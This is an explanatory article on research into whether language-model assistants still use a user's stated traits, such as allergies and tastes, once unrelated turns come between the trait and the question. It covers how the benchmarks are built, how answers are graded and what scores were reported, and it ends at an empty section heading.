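# Do Answers Tailored to a User Survive Irrelevant Material in Long Conversations?

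## What does it mean for an answer to depend on the user, and what is a distractor?

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which produce a reply by continuing the text they receive. People ask them for both facts and advice, and good advice depends on who is asking. Research on personalization studies whether replies fit the user. Some of this research looks at conversations in which a user discloses something about themselves, the conversation moves on to other matters, and some turns later the user asks a question whose right answer depends on the disclosure.

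Suppose a user mentions a severe peanut allergy, then asks for the capital of Mongolia, the number of moons around Mars and the painter of *The Night Watch*. The assistant answers all three correctly. The user then asks whether to book tickets for a big Thai food festival that has nearly sold out. "Yes, go" would be a good answer for a user the assistant knew nothing about, but it is a bad one here because a lot of Thai cooking contains peanuts. The assistant may still say yes and suggest asking each stall about ingredients, but it has to bring up the allergy. *CURATE* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) builds its entire test from cases like this.

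### What the model reads at each turn

The trivia could affect the answer, even though none of it concerns allergies or festivals, because the model receives it along with the question. *Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) explains that most chat systems keep no state between turns. Their only memory is the conversation itself, which the software sends to the model again with every new message. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* calls each request "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Context windows* says the input at each turn contains all the previous conversation plus the new message.

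When the festival question arrives, the model receives one text containing the allergy, three trivia questions, their answers and the festival question, and it computes its reply from all of them. The allergy is available without any special memory feature, but so is the trivia, and no label marks the allergy as important or the trivia as finished. Barry and Hines use the term "context pollution" for outdated or irrelevant material that stays in the transcript and keeps influencing replies.

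The length of such a text is measured in tokens, the units a model reads, each about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the most tokens a model can handle at once, including its own reply. For Anthropic's larger models, that is up to a million tokens, far more than a few trivia questions take up. A model does not always reread the whole conversation, because some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages as new ones arrive, and some systems replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary. If the allergy is lost this way, the model cannot use it. The more puzzling failures occur when the sentence about the allergy is still in the text.

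### Traits, answers and distractors

A *stated trait* is a lasting fact, need or preference that the user has disclosed in the conversation. *Jarvis* (2026), which describes a voice assistant, contrasts "I usually spend forty dollars" with "Only sixty tonight". The system saves the usual budget to the user's profile but applies tonight's limit only to tonight's order. The usual budget is a stated trait, as is a peanut allergy, but tonight's limit is not, because it is temporary. A user's *persona* is the set of their stated traits.

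A user can disclose a trait directly or indirectly. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) wrote each trait into a conversation in three ways. In the open version for a pollen allergy, the user says that pollen brings on hay fever every spring. In the incidental version, the user wants help polishing an email that mentions sneezing and a plan to meet at a tea house instead of the park. In the third version, the user talks about watery eyes on windy days among the blossoms and asks for tablets that won't cause drowsiness, but the word "allergy" never appears.

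A *persona-conditioned answer* is one whose correctness depends on a stated trait of the user, so a generic answer would often be wrong for them. Whether a trait matters depends on the question. If a user with a peanut allergy asks for the population of Bangkok, the generic answer is right.

A *distractor* is material in the conversation that should not change the answer to the final question. An *unrelated distractor* shares no topic with the trait or the question, like the moons of Mars. A *competing distractor* resembles the trait or pulls against it: the user's partner adores pad thai, say, or a colleague can't eat shellfish. The partner's taste is a fair reason to want to go to the festival, but it doesn't make peanuts any safer for the user. (Writers of multiple-choice tests also use "distractor" for an incorrect choice. "Wrong option" is the less confusing name for that.)

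Before they can score anything, test designers have to decide what counts as a distractor, which means judging what ought to affect the answer. If a user who mentioned an allergy later says, in the middle of unrelated trivia, that an allergist has just ruled it out, that remark is not a distractor because it should change the answer.

### Four places to fail

To answer the festival question correctly, an assistant has to do four things. It has to recognize the trait as something about the user worth remembering, and find it again after more text has followed. It then has to see that the trait matters now, which requires knowing that Thai food often contains peanuts, since the user's question mentions neither peanuts nor allergies. Finally, it has to act on the trait in its reply. If the assistant answers "yes, book now", the reply doesn't show which of these steps failed.

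Feng and colleagues tried to measure noticing a trait separately from acting on it. They gave 16 systems two tests on each of 1,000 traits. One test asks for the trait directly ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?"). The other sets a task in which the trait should shape the reply without naming it, such as suggesting a place and a packing list for a spring picnic. Noticing depended heavily on how the user had disclosed the trait. With the whole history in its context, Claude 4.6 Sonnet passed 99.3% of the direct questions when the user had stated the trait openly and 49.0% when it had appeared only as a side detail in some other task. Even the best systems acted on no more than about two thirds of the traits they could correctly report, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, acted on 16.3% of them.

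The experimenters then examined 722 failures of Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations and looks them up later. In every case, the system had reported the trait correctly when asked but failed to use it in the task. The experimenters first gave the model the original passage of conversation. This repaired 30.7% of the failures, which they attributed to retrieval, the search for relevant passages. Giving the model the trait itself as a bare sentence repaired another 53.0%, which they classed as failures of comprehension. The remaining 16.2% stayed wrong even with a sentence like "This user has a pollen allergy" in the prompt.

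The middle category probably mixes different kinds of failure. A single sentence about pollen, placed next to a question about a picnic, states the trait plainly but also strongly hints that it matters. In some of the failures this sentence fixed, the model may therefore have understood the trait but missed its relevance. The answers also came from GPT-4o-mini, so the proportions may differ for stronger models. The remaining 16.2% is still hard to dismiss, and *TellOnce* (2026) reports a similar problem in coding agents, where a system can store a user's correction, retrieve it and show it to the model, and the finished work can still violate it.

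### A requirement with two sides

Success requires more than keeping the same answer when irrelevant material is added. An assistant that ignored its users completely and told everyone to book the festival would meet that standard too.

Write A(t, d, q) for the answer an assistant gives to question q when the user has trait t and the conversation also contains distractors d. For a persona-conditioned answer, two conditions have to hold together:

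- A(t, d, q) = A(t, d′, q), for any two sets of distractors d and d′;
- A(t, d, q) ≠ A(t′, d, q), whenever the traits t and t′ call for different answers.

Two answers count as equal here if they have the same substance. Their wording may differ as long as both take the allergy into account. An assistant that warns every user about peanuts, allergic or not, meets the stability condition but fails the other condition, because its answers don't depend on the user.

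An experiment can test stability by keeping the question fixed and changing the material around it. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) does this with self-contained problems that involve no user, testing whether a model solves a problem differently merely because unrelated material comes before it. One of its fillers is Shakespeare, chosen because nobody could take it for a clue. Testing sensitivity means changing the user while everything else stays the same. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) does this with minimal pairs that share a scenario, question and saved facts but differ in one belief about the user, for instance through the added note "Prefers short, simple answers".

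That note also shows how sensitivity can go too far. A user who likes brevity should get a shorter answer about term and whole life insurance, but not one that leaves out the deciding point without saying so. *Remembered as Brief* counts these omissions. *Over-personalization* means using a trait where it is irrelevant or applying it too broadly. *Under-personalization* means failing to use a relevant trait, as in the festival case.

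### Two neighbouring problems

Recall from long texts is a related problem. Accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect that Anthropic's guide calls "context rot", and a model that can't retrieve the allergy can't use it. But a model asked "What am I allergic to?" already knows what to look for, whereas one asked "should I book?" must first work out that there is anything to look for. The gap that Feng and colleagues measured between reporting a trait and acting on it is the best reason to treat the two problems separately, since a model can score high on recall and still give advice that ignores the trait.

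The other related area of research is easy to confuse with this one, mostly because of the word "persona". Many papers use it for a character that the model itself must play, such as a sea captain or a tax lawyer, which is more clearly called an "assigned role". *Persistent Personas?* (2025) follows assigned roles through long dialogues, partly by comparing the model's answers on a personality questionnaire with the role's profile. *Principled Personas* (2025) tests whether irrelevant details of an assigned role, such as a name or a favourite colour, affect how well the model performs tasks. They had significant effects on between 14% and 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the detail. This is also a failure to ignore irrelevant material, but the details describe the model's role rather than the user. Slipping out of character makes the model's portrayal worse, whereas forgetting a user's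 trait, such as an allergy, can lead to an answer that harms the user.

### Where the tests come from

The practice of deliberately adding irrelevant text came to large language models through school arithmetic. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 arithmetic word problems that models could already solve and inserted one irrelevant sentence into each. One problem asks how old Jessica is now if she is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The inserted sentence compares the ages of Claire's father and Jessica twenty years ago, which doesn't affect the answer, 24. They varied the topic, names and numbers in the added sentences to produce 58,052 problems, known as GSM-IC.

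When prompted to write out its reasoning, OpenAI's Codex model solved 95.0% of the original problems but only 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 altered ones. A stricter score counts an original problem as solved only if the model gets every altered version right. No prompting method scored above 18% on this measure in its plain form. The best result rose to 28% when the prompt included a worked example containing an irrelevant sentence, and to 45% with a majority vote over 20 attempts. The measure is harsh, since each problem had about 40 versions in the sample, but it shows how few problems the model could solve whichever irrelevant sentence was added.

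Accuracy was 80.7% when the added sentence was off the topic of the problem and 63.1% when it was on topic. One of the errors that Shi and colleagues print could almost come from a test of personalization, because the solution attributes one person's habit to another. Maria buys a bar of soap every two months and her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months, but the solution has Maria buying soap every ten months.

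Codex is long out of date, but newer models have the same weakness. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models, most of them from 2025, on questions preceded by random conversations from real chatbot users. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score dropped from 84.4% to 72.0% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Averaged over eleven test sets, the seven models lost between 16% and 29% of their score with the random conversations, and every one of them lost more with misleading material written to resemble the question. Lee and colleagues also measured attention inside a model and found that it fell disproportionately on the distracting text.

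Tests that combined distraction with personas came in 2024, using a method from software engineering called metamorphic testing. Engineers use it when they have no answer key. They change the input in a way that should not affect the output, and count how often the output changes anyway. In *Persona-centric Metamorphic Relation guided Robustness Evaluation for Multi-turn Dialogue Modelling*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) applied three kinds of change to test seven dialogue models. These models choose a reply from a list of candidates, given the conversation so far and a short profile of the speaker.

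| Change to the input | Example | How often the chosen reply changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the profile | "I am afraid of heights" becomes "I have acrophobia" | 20% to 34% |
| Substitute the other speaker's profile | "I work as an attorney" becomes "I am a homebody" | 38% to 48% |
| Swap neighbouring letters in the profile | "afraid" becomes "afarid" | 34% to 41% |

The rewording result is the most informative because the two profiles mean the same thing, so the reply should not change. Substituting the other speaker's profile is a doubtful test. Chen and colleagues expected the reply to stay the same, but a speaker who is no longer an attorney should sometimes reply differently, so some of the changes may be correct under the two-sided requirement. The profile also describes the speaker whose reply the model is choosing, so it is an assigned role.

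The later tests use the same method but change what is at stake. In the arithmetic problems, the question names Jessica, and everything needed to answer it is within a sentence or two. In the dialogue tests, the model receives the profile as a separate input and is meant to consult it. The model has neither kind of help with the user who has a peanut allergy. The fact that decides the answer is about the person asking, it came up several turns earlier among other remarks, and the question about the festival doesn't refer to it.

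## How are distractors added to a conversation, and how is their effect measured?

To test whether irrelevant material changes the advice a user gets, experimenters need pairs of conversations that are identical apart from that material. Ordinary chat logs don't contain such pairs, so experimenters build them. They write a user trait and a question whose answer depends on it, then compare the answers given with and without the irrelevant text. The results depend on which text they insert, how they phrase the question and who grades the answers.

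### Choosing what to insert

The inserted text can come from real chats. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a test built from 1,000 pairs of a preference and a question. Each preference is separated from its question by turns from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of one million real conversations between people and chatbots. This text is close to what people really type, but it may include a stranger's remark, such as "I'm vegan", that the model can reasonably attribute to the same user. If the final question is about restaurants, that remark is relevant to the answer and no longer a distractor.

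Trivia, the filler in *CURATE*, mostly avoids this problem, since a user reveals very little by asking for the capital of Mongolia. But few people use an assistant mainly for trivia. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write the filler for its test, RealPref. This filler consists of everyday requests, such as help with a Wi-Fi connection, and the model was told to leave out personal background and preferences.

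Experimenters also choose how much to insert and where. Zhao and colleagues used up to 300 turns, or about 103,000 tokens. They normally put the preference in the first turn and the question in the last, so each added turn both lengthens the conversation and moves the preference further from the question. A drop in accuracy could come from either change. To separate the two, Guo and colleagues compared two conversations of about 142,000 tokens each. One has filler scattered throughout the user's history, while the other has most of it at the end, between the user's last personal remark and the question. The GPT-5 models scored lower on the second, so distance matters even when length stays the same.

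Material can also come before the trait. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues inserted a contradictory preference ahead of the one they were testing.

### Distractors that share words with the relevant conversation

Competing distractors take more work to create than unrelated ones, such as trivia and Wi-Fi problems, because they have to resemble the relevant material without changing the right answer. In *UTILMEM*, Qing, Shi and Vosoughi (2026) found a way to generate competing distractors in bulk. Their test has 1,717 questions about coursework, personal finance, mental health, fitness and company filings. Each question draws on several earlier conversations and calls for a long answer, such as a plan or a summary. The company filings have little to do with anyone's traits, but the method for generating distractors would work for any test of user traits.

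A model, Qwen3-Max, writes the distractors in two stages. It first reads one relevant conversation and proposes several directions for a distractor, choosing from a list of themes. For coursework, the themes include science-fiction storytelling, cooking and music theory. Each direction specifies

- a new subject and a purpose for the conversation;
- whatever makes it obviously different from the original;
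- five to ten words or phrases to carry over.

The model then turns each direction into a complete conversation about as long as the original. It is instructed to work in the borrowed words naturally and to make the new subject's vocabulary dominate, so that a human reader notices the difference at once. The new conversation may not copy or contradict the facts in the original. The ban on contradictions is essential because a contradiction of the user's earlier remarks could be a genuine update to them.

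One user in the test asks how their body responded as their long runs got longer, from calf cramps early on to stomach trouble later. The distractor describes a robotic rover with a drifting sensor that also goes on a run of two and a half hours and shows signs of fatigue. Another user wants a plan for when they freeze in therapy and can't communicate, and the distractor describes a rescue dog that freezes at the vet's.

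Each history contains the relevant conversations, their look-alikes and some conversations from the other four subject areas, which serve as unrelated distractors. The program sorts them by date. Histories average about 120,000 tokens.

Qing and colleagues isolated the effect of distractors by giving three models all the relevant conversations, so the necessary facts were always present, and shuffling in up to 40 distractors. Two other models graded each answer against a reference answer written from the relevant conversations alone, on a scale where 100 means equally good. The smallest model, Qwen3-30B, scored about 67 with ten unrelated conversations added and 48 with ten look-alikes. The largest, Qwen3-Max, scored about 71 and 63. Around two look-alikes were enough to lower each model's score by a quarter.

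The distractors' resemblance mattered most when there were few of them. With 40 look-alike distractors, Qwen3-Max scored 57, and with 40 unrelated conversations, no model scored much above 60.

Part of the steep early fall may come from the scoring method. With no distractors, the graded answer was the reference answer, lightly reworded, so its score of 100 was almost guaranteed. Any added text may lead a model to write a different plan, and a judge comparing that plan with the reference could mark it down even if it is just as good. The gap between look-alikes and unrelated conversations is more trustworthy because the judges compared both sets of answers with the same references.

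### Products that match the request but not the user

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents serve 56 invented users in simulations of a delivery service, local businesses and a travel agency. They learn about each user from chats and records of orders, searches and reviews. Chen and colleagues added noise to these histories, including irrelevant actions, ambiguous signals and short-lived whims that could pass for a change of taste.

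The agent can also go wrong by picking a product that fits the literal request but breaks a preference. For example, one user drinks high-caffeine coffee in the morning but can only handle low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon. This user asks for a coffee to stay alert in a meeting on the 26th, without giving the time. The agent should ask when it is, and will learn that the meeting is in the afternoon. The grading checklist requires a coffee, low in caffeine, delivered to the user's workplace, so a high-caffeine coffee would fail the caffeine check even though it fits the literal request.

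Chen and colleagues analysed the failures of two DeepSeek models and found that the agents often chose highly rated or popular items over ones that suited the user. A high rating acts much like a competing distractor, except that it appears in the search results rather than the conversation. Agents can easily favour it because it is a good reason to choose a product for an unknown customer.

### Building one test item

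One item in RealPref is about an invented user who finds gym routines monotonous and prefers dancing at community events. An experimenter could build such an item as follows.

The user's trait comes first, and it has to be one that a model can't guess. Guo and colleagues avoided preferences such as disliking fast food, because a model could satisfy them with the sensible advice it would give anyone.

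The next step is to add a question that a generic answer would probably get wrong. In this example, the user asks for ways to stay active in their free time, and a typical reply would include the gym. The question must not reveal the trait. For a user who prefers traditional inns, "Where should I stay in Japan?" works well, but adding that they want to immerse themselves in the local culture would hint at that preference.

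The experimenter then writes the passage that discloses the trait. The user might say outright that gym workouts are boring, or might wonder how anyone drags themselves onto a treadmill every day. Experimenters need to check indirect disclosures, because the hint may be too subtle for anyone to understand. In a test by Guo and colleagues, people who saw only the relevant passages answered a multiple-choice question correctly 98% of the time when the user had hinted at the preference in one conversation, and 96% of the time when it had emerged over several. If a model fails the same items in a long conversation, the cause is probably not that the hints were too subtle.

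Someone has to read the distractors added to a conversation to check that they are irrelevant to the advice being tested. If the advice is about dancing, a request for help with a spreadsheet is irrelevant, but a mention of a knee operation is not, because it should affect the answer.

Finally, the experimenter decides what counts as a fitting answer before seeing any replies. A reply might recommend dance events and then add a gym membership. RealPref's five-point scale for alignment with the preference gives a 3 to replies that suggest both the preferred and the less preferred thing. A pass-or-fail test needs a rule for whether such replies pass, and a strict rule can give a much lower score than a lenient one.

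### Why one score is not enough

Suppose an experimenter has 100 items like this and poses each question under three conditions. The figures are invented.

1. Without the trait or any distractors, 15 answers happen to fit the user.
2. With the trait but no distractors, 80 answers fit.
3. With both the trait and the distractors, 50 answers fit.

The score falls by 30 points between the second and third conditions. Matching the answers item by item shows more:

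| | Fits with distractors | Doesn't fit with distractors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fits without distractors** | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| **Doesn't fit without distractors** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The model lost 35 of its 80 good answers, or 44%. The net fall is only 30 points because five other answers became good, perhaps by luck. The net fall, (35 − 5)/100, measures how much worse the advice is overall. The loss rate, 35/80, is the chance that a user who would have received a good answer no longer does.

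Each condition rules out a different mistake. If the experimenter ran only the third, a score of 50% could mean either that distractors had ruined half the answers or that the model couldn't use the traits even without distractors. *VitaBench 2.0* shows that the second explanation is a real possibility. The Claude models still scored only 51.2 out of 100 when they were given the users' true preferences directly and didn't have to infer them from noisy histories, so noise in the histories can't explain most of their failures.

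The condition without the trait shows how much of the score depends on knowing the user, so it reveals an assistant that gives everyone the same cautious advice. In the example, knowing the trait adds 65 fitting answers without distractors (80 − 15) and 35 with them (50 − 15). Distractors therefore remove 30/65, or 46%, of the benefit. If generic answers had fitted 45 users instead of 15, the same score of 50 would mean that knowing the trait added only 5 fitting answers.

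A model can reply differently to the same text, so some answers change by chance. Running the second condition twice shows how many. If 6 of the 80 good answers are no longer good on the repeat, about 6 of the 35 losses were probably caused by chance, not by distractors.

The precision of the measured fall also depends on the number of items. For paired answers, the standard error of the net fall is √(L + G − (L − G)²/n)/n, where L is the number of answers lost, G the number gained and n the number of items. Here it is √(40 − 9)/100, or about 5.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19 to 41 points, so 100 items are more than enough to detect a fall of this size. If 8 answers were lost and 3 gained, the net fall would be 5 points and the interval would include zero.

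### How the form of the question changes the score

Open questions are closest to ordinary use, but someone has to grade the replies. Many tests therefore use multiple-choice questions, which need no grader. Guo and colleagues compared the two formats, along with a true-or-false version.

For the user who dislikes gym routines, the four options are dance events, regular classes at a gym, a structured programme at home and a weightlifting schedule. The last three involve a fixed routine, so dancing stands out even to someone who knows nothing about the user. Guo and colleagues call this the "odd one out" problem. It is hard to avoid when the trait is a dislike, because all the wrong options have to include what the user dislikes.

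Without seeing any conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the right option in the multiple-choice questions 56.3% of the time, when random guessing would give 25%. In the true-or-false version, where the user asks whether one particular option would suit them, it scored 54.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both versions use the same options, so if the right ones were simply more appealing, the model should have done well on both. It seems instead to have found the right answers by comparing the options.

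A multiple-choice score of 70% is 45 points above random guessing but only about 14 points above Gemini's score with no knowledge of the user. Distractors can hardly push a score below that no-knowledge score, so the test will understate the damage they do.

True-or-false questions also have a weakness, because wording such as "Would this be the one for me?" prompts the model to consider the user. An open question, such as a plain request for ideas, gives no such hint, so the model has to recognize on its own that the user's tastes matter. Open questions separated the GPT-5 models from the others more clearly than the other two forms did, and Guo and colleagues recommend them as the main version of their test.

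PrefEval shows a similar gap between formats. With about 3,000 tokens between the preference and the question, and no reminder to consider the preference, six models scored between 42% and 74% on multiple-choice questions. On open questions at that length, most of the models Zhao and colleagues tested scored below 10%. Each multiple-choice question has one option that follows the preference and three that conflict with it, so here too models may score higher because they can pick the odd one out.

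Zhao and colleagues still consider multiple choice a useful shortcut because the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.73. This is weaker support than it sounds, since one score accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.73² ≈ 0.53). The correlation also pools six models, five prompting methods and twelve conversation lengths. Both scores fall as conversations get longer, which produces a correlation even if the two formats rank the models differently at any given length. Multiple choice is good enough for a quick comparison, but it can't measure how often real advice would fit the user.

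### Grading open answers

Thousands of open-ended answers are too many for people to read, so most experimenters use a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's answers. In PrefEval, the judge makes four yes-or-no checks on each reply, and a program uses the results to sort errors into four types. The examples here are invented and involve a user who dislikes jazz and wants tips for a trip to New Orleans.

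| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Unaware of the preference | "Don't miss the jazz clubs." |
| Invents a preference | "Since you love live jazz, try Frenchmen Street." |
| Inconsistent | "As you dislike jazz, start with a jazz brunch." |
| Unhelpful | "I don't know your tastes, so I can't suggest anything." |

Preference-following accuracy is the share of replies with none of these errors. Unhelpful replies count as errors; otherwise, a model could avoid every violation by recommending nothing.

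Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of the judge's decisions by hand and found that 5% were wrong. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could plausibly be from 3% to 9%. Errors like these usually make distractors look less harmful than they are. If a judge got 5% of both good and bad answers wrong in the example of 100 items, the scores of 80 and 50 would come out as 77 and 50, and the measured fall would shrink from 30 points to 27. The distortion is worse near zero, where a model with a true accuracy of 2% would appear to score almost 7%.

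Other checks have compared judges with people or with each other. Guo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between their judge's scores and human scores on 100 answers. The two judges in *UTILMEM* gave the same score out of ten in only 43% of cases, but were within one point in 83%. Both came from OpenAI's GPT family, so they may also miss the same errors.

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests the judges themselves. Its 403 scenarios each have a conversation history, a request and two replies. One reply uses the user's information properly and the other contains a single deliberate error. The judge sees one reply at a time and decides whether it uses the user's information properly, too little or too much. Some errors are mixed, such as following an outdated preference instead of the current one, and for these Liu and colleagues accepted either "too little" or "too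 much" as correct.

Human annotators judged 100 of the scenarios under the same conditions. The table gives the percentage of errors each judge recognized and, in the last column, the percentage of good replies it wrongly rejected.

| Judge | All errors | Too little use | Too much use | Mixed errors | Good replies rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two people | 76 | 94 | 56 | 81 | 6 |
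| Kimi K2.5 | 68 | 64 | 70 | 71 | 26 |
| GLM-5 | 58 | 58 | 60 | 54 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55 | 58 | 53 | 54 | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29 | 25 | 33 | 29 | 1 |

The last column is essential because a judge that always answered "too much" would get credit for 67.7% of the errors on the full set of 403 scenarios, more than any of these four models, while rejecting every good reply.

The largest gap between people and models is in recognizing under-personalization, which is the failure that distractors are most likely to cause. The models often detected an error but got its direction wrong, classing 26.6% of these replies as using the user's information too much. This doesn't affect a pass-or-fail score, since the reply fails either way, but it would badly mislead anyone trying to find out why a model fails. People found over-personalization much harder to spot, perhaps because they disagree about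 how much personalization is too much. They recognized fewer of these errors than Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 did, but more than the other two models.

The judges had different tasks, so these results don't necessarily contradict the 5% error rate in PrefEval. In *PERSEVALBENCH*, the judge must use the whole history to determine which facts matter and how much weight to give them. In PrefEval, it checks a reply against one known preference. RealPref's judge receives only the preference, the question and the reply. This makes judging much easier, but such a judge can't detect that the user later changed their mind, or that the reply misused some other trait.

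For *CURATE*, Alberts and colleagues showed their judge a shortened conversation. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this works as long as the cuts don't remove context needed to judge the reply. In a sample of 50 scenarios, removing unrelated turns raised the share of good replies that judges rejected from 12.4% to only 14.4%, while removing the same number of relevant turns raised it to 67.6%. On the full set, judges rejected 24% of good replies when they saw only the turns that stated the relevant information. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of these mistakes and traced 78% to missing context. For example, a reply might mention something the user had said in a deleted turn, and the judge would treat it as invented.

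Judges did much better when they could compare two replies. When they scored each reply separately from 1 to 5, they gave the good one a higher score in 63% of pairs. When they saw both together, they picked the good one 89% of the time. An experimenter could therefore show a judge the answers written with and without distractors, unlabeled and in random order. This comparison would show which answer fits the user better, but not whether either is good enough.

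### What invented users can and cannot show

The users in all these tests are at least partly artificial. PrefEval places invented preferences among real strangers' chats. Guo and colleagues generated 100 users from short descriptions. *VitaBench 2.0* has handmade users, because Chen and colleagues didn't trust language models to produce realistic ones. *UTILMEM* starts from real material, but some of its users are composites. Its mental health histories combine posts from different Reddit forums, so a single history may draw on several people. A model removes combinations that contradict each other, such as those with incompatible descriptions of the same person.

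Generated material also contains mistakes. Annotators checked 100 of the deliberately flawed replies in *PERSEVALBENCH* and found that 12 didn't contain the intended error, which Liu and colleagues then corrected. At the same rate, about 36 of the other 303 would have the same problem, making the judges look somewhat worse than they are. Checks for realism are usually limited. When people compared RealPref's conversations with PrefEval's, they found RealPref's more consistent and plausible in 69% of pairs and less so in 13%. This makes RealPref the more convincing of the two artificial tests, but nobody in that experiment compared either with real users' conversations.

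Real histories are harder to control, because an experimenter can't remove a peanut allergy from one and leave everything else the same. Deleting the sentence that mentions the allergy isn't enough, since the person may also have asked for nut-free recipes or complained about airline snacks. No one knows for certain, either, which answer would have suited that person best. With an invented user, the experimenter knows the trait, can remove it completely and can add the same distractors to every conversation. This control makes the three-way comparison possible, and it is a good reason to trust these tests when they show that distractors changed an answer. The tests don't measure how often that happens to real users, because it depends on what people tell their assistants, how they say it and what else they talk about, and the experimenters chose all of these for the invented users.

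## How much do unrelated turns weaken answers that depend on the user?

One item in PrefEval closely resembles the festival case. The user has a severe peanut allergy, is visiting Thailand next month and asks for authentic Thai restaurants. The models that Zhao and colleagues tested gave a suitable answer about 80% of the time when questions like this came straight after the preference. That fell to less than 30% with five turns of unrelated chat in between.

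Those models date from 2024. Newer ones do better in later tests, but those tests use different questions, filler and scoring, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better models.

### The first few turns do most of the damage

These figures are for preferences that the user states outright in one sentence. They are zero-shot results, meaning the model gets the question without any added hint, example or reminder. The table shows results for longer conversations. Each figure is the share of answers that respect the preference, averaged over the test's 20 topics. A dash marks a conversation too long for the model's context window.

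| Model | 10 turns (3,000 tokens) | 70 turns (23,000 tokens) | 300 turns (100,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 13% | 8% | 8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16% | 9% | 7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 15% | 12% | – |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 10% | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 12% | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 10% | – | – |

The first five unrelated turns lowered scores by more than 50 percentage points, and by ten turns scores were too low to fall much further. Going from 70 turns to 300 added almost 80,000 tokens but barely changed the scores. Claude 3 Sonnet went from 7.8% to 8.1% and Claude 3 Haiku from 8.8% to 7.5%, with a standard error of almost one point on each score.

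Length alone can't explain the early fall. Ten turns take up less than 2% of the Claude 3 models' context window, and a one-sentence reminder to respect the preference brought Claude 3 Sonnet back up to 99%. The model could still find the preference after ten turns, but didn't use it without the reminder.

At ten turns, eight of ten models scored below 10% on the restaurant questions, but only Llama 3 8B averaged below 10% across all topics. The claim in the paper's abstract that most models score below 10% is therefore true of the restaurant questions but not of the overall average.

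Even the low scores at 300 turns probably overstate how often the models used the preference. In one item, a user with a phobia of birds asks for a good pet for an apartment. Recommending a cat is fine whether or not the model takes the phobia into account. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 21% on the questions about pets at both ten and 300 turns, as expected if those answers never depended on the preference. It scored 2% at 300 turns on sports, where answers seem less likely to fit the preference by chance. The judge's 5% error rate also inflates scores this low, so a measured 8% could mean a true score of about 3%.

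Diet was one of the models' worst topics, and mistakes there can do more harm than a bad film recommendation. After ten turns, the six models in the table followed between 2% and 9% of dietary preferences.

Zhao and colleagues also tried some of the strongest models of the time, but only on the restaurant questions.

| Model | 10 turns | 300 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 9% |
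| o1-preview | 50% | 14% |

The percentages fit a set of 56 questions, so 7% is four good answers and Gemini's apparent improvement is a single answer. OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before replying, was the only model that still followed many preferences after ten turns. Its result is more informative because its score could fall much further than the others, and it went from about 28 good answers to eight in the longer conversations. With a reminder it scored 98% at both lengths, so it could still find the preference after 300 turns.

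Real conversations are usually much shorter than 300 turns. Guo and colleagues found that conversations in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, averaged about 2.5 turns, and only 3.7% went past ten. For a single chat, the steep loss within the first five turns therefore matters more than what happens at 300. Very long histories become relevant when an assistant carries earlier conversations into new ones.

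### Preferences that the user only implies

PrefEval presents each of its 1,000 preferences in three forms. In the explicit form, the user states the preference outright, for example that they don't enjoy games with pixel art. In the choice-based form, the user asks what to play next, gets four suggestions, and picks the only one without pixel art, saying the others don't quite appeal. In the third form, the preference comes up in passing during a longer chat about something else. For example, a school librarian planning a reading event mentions liking places with a café that sells gluten-free snacks "due to my severe intolerance".

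After ten turns, the six models followed 10% to 17% of the explicit preferences, 6% to 8% of the choice-based ones and 6% to 11% of those mentioned in passing. These scores are all too low to show much about the difference between the forms, so Zhao and colleagues compared the forms with a reminder in place. At ten turns, the six models then averaged 84% for explicit preferences, 72% for choice-based ones and 65% for those mentioned in passing.

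Recent preferences were harder to use when mentioned in passing than when stated explicitly, but the size of the gap varied by model. Claude 3 Haiku scored 92% on explicit preferences and 61% on those mentioned in passing, while Claude 3 Sonnet scored 99% and 93%. By 300 turns, after 100,000 tokens of other material, Claude 3 Sonnet scored about 55% on all three forms, so stating a preference explicitly no longer helped.

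Some of the differences may come from how much a user's words reveal. Someone who turns down three games with pixel art might dislike something else about them, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a choice doesn't always show which preference is behind it. By contrast, Guo and colleagues point out that the librarian's remark states the intolerance openly, so a model has to notice it but doesn't have to infer it.

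Their own test, RealPref, includes hints that do require inference, such as the remark about treadmills. With about 37,000 tokens of history, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did significantly worse on preferences that users had only implied than on ones they had stated. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best when the user had stated the preference directly in a single turn, and worse when it was part of a longer chat, whether or not the user had stated it explicitly there. For Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B, the way the user expressed the preference made no significant difference. Guo and colleagues suspect that clearer statements don't help models like these because the models rarely use the user's preferences when writing open-ended answers.

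### What the wrong answers look like

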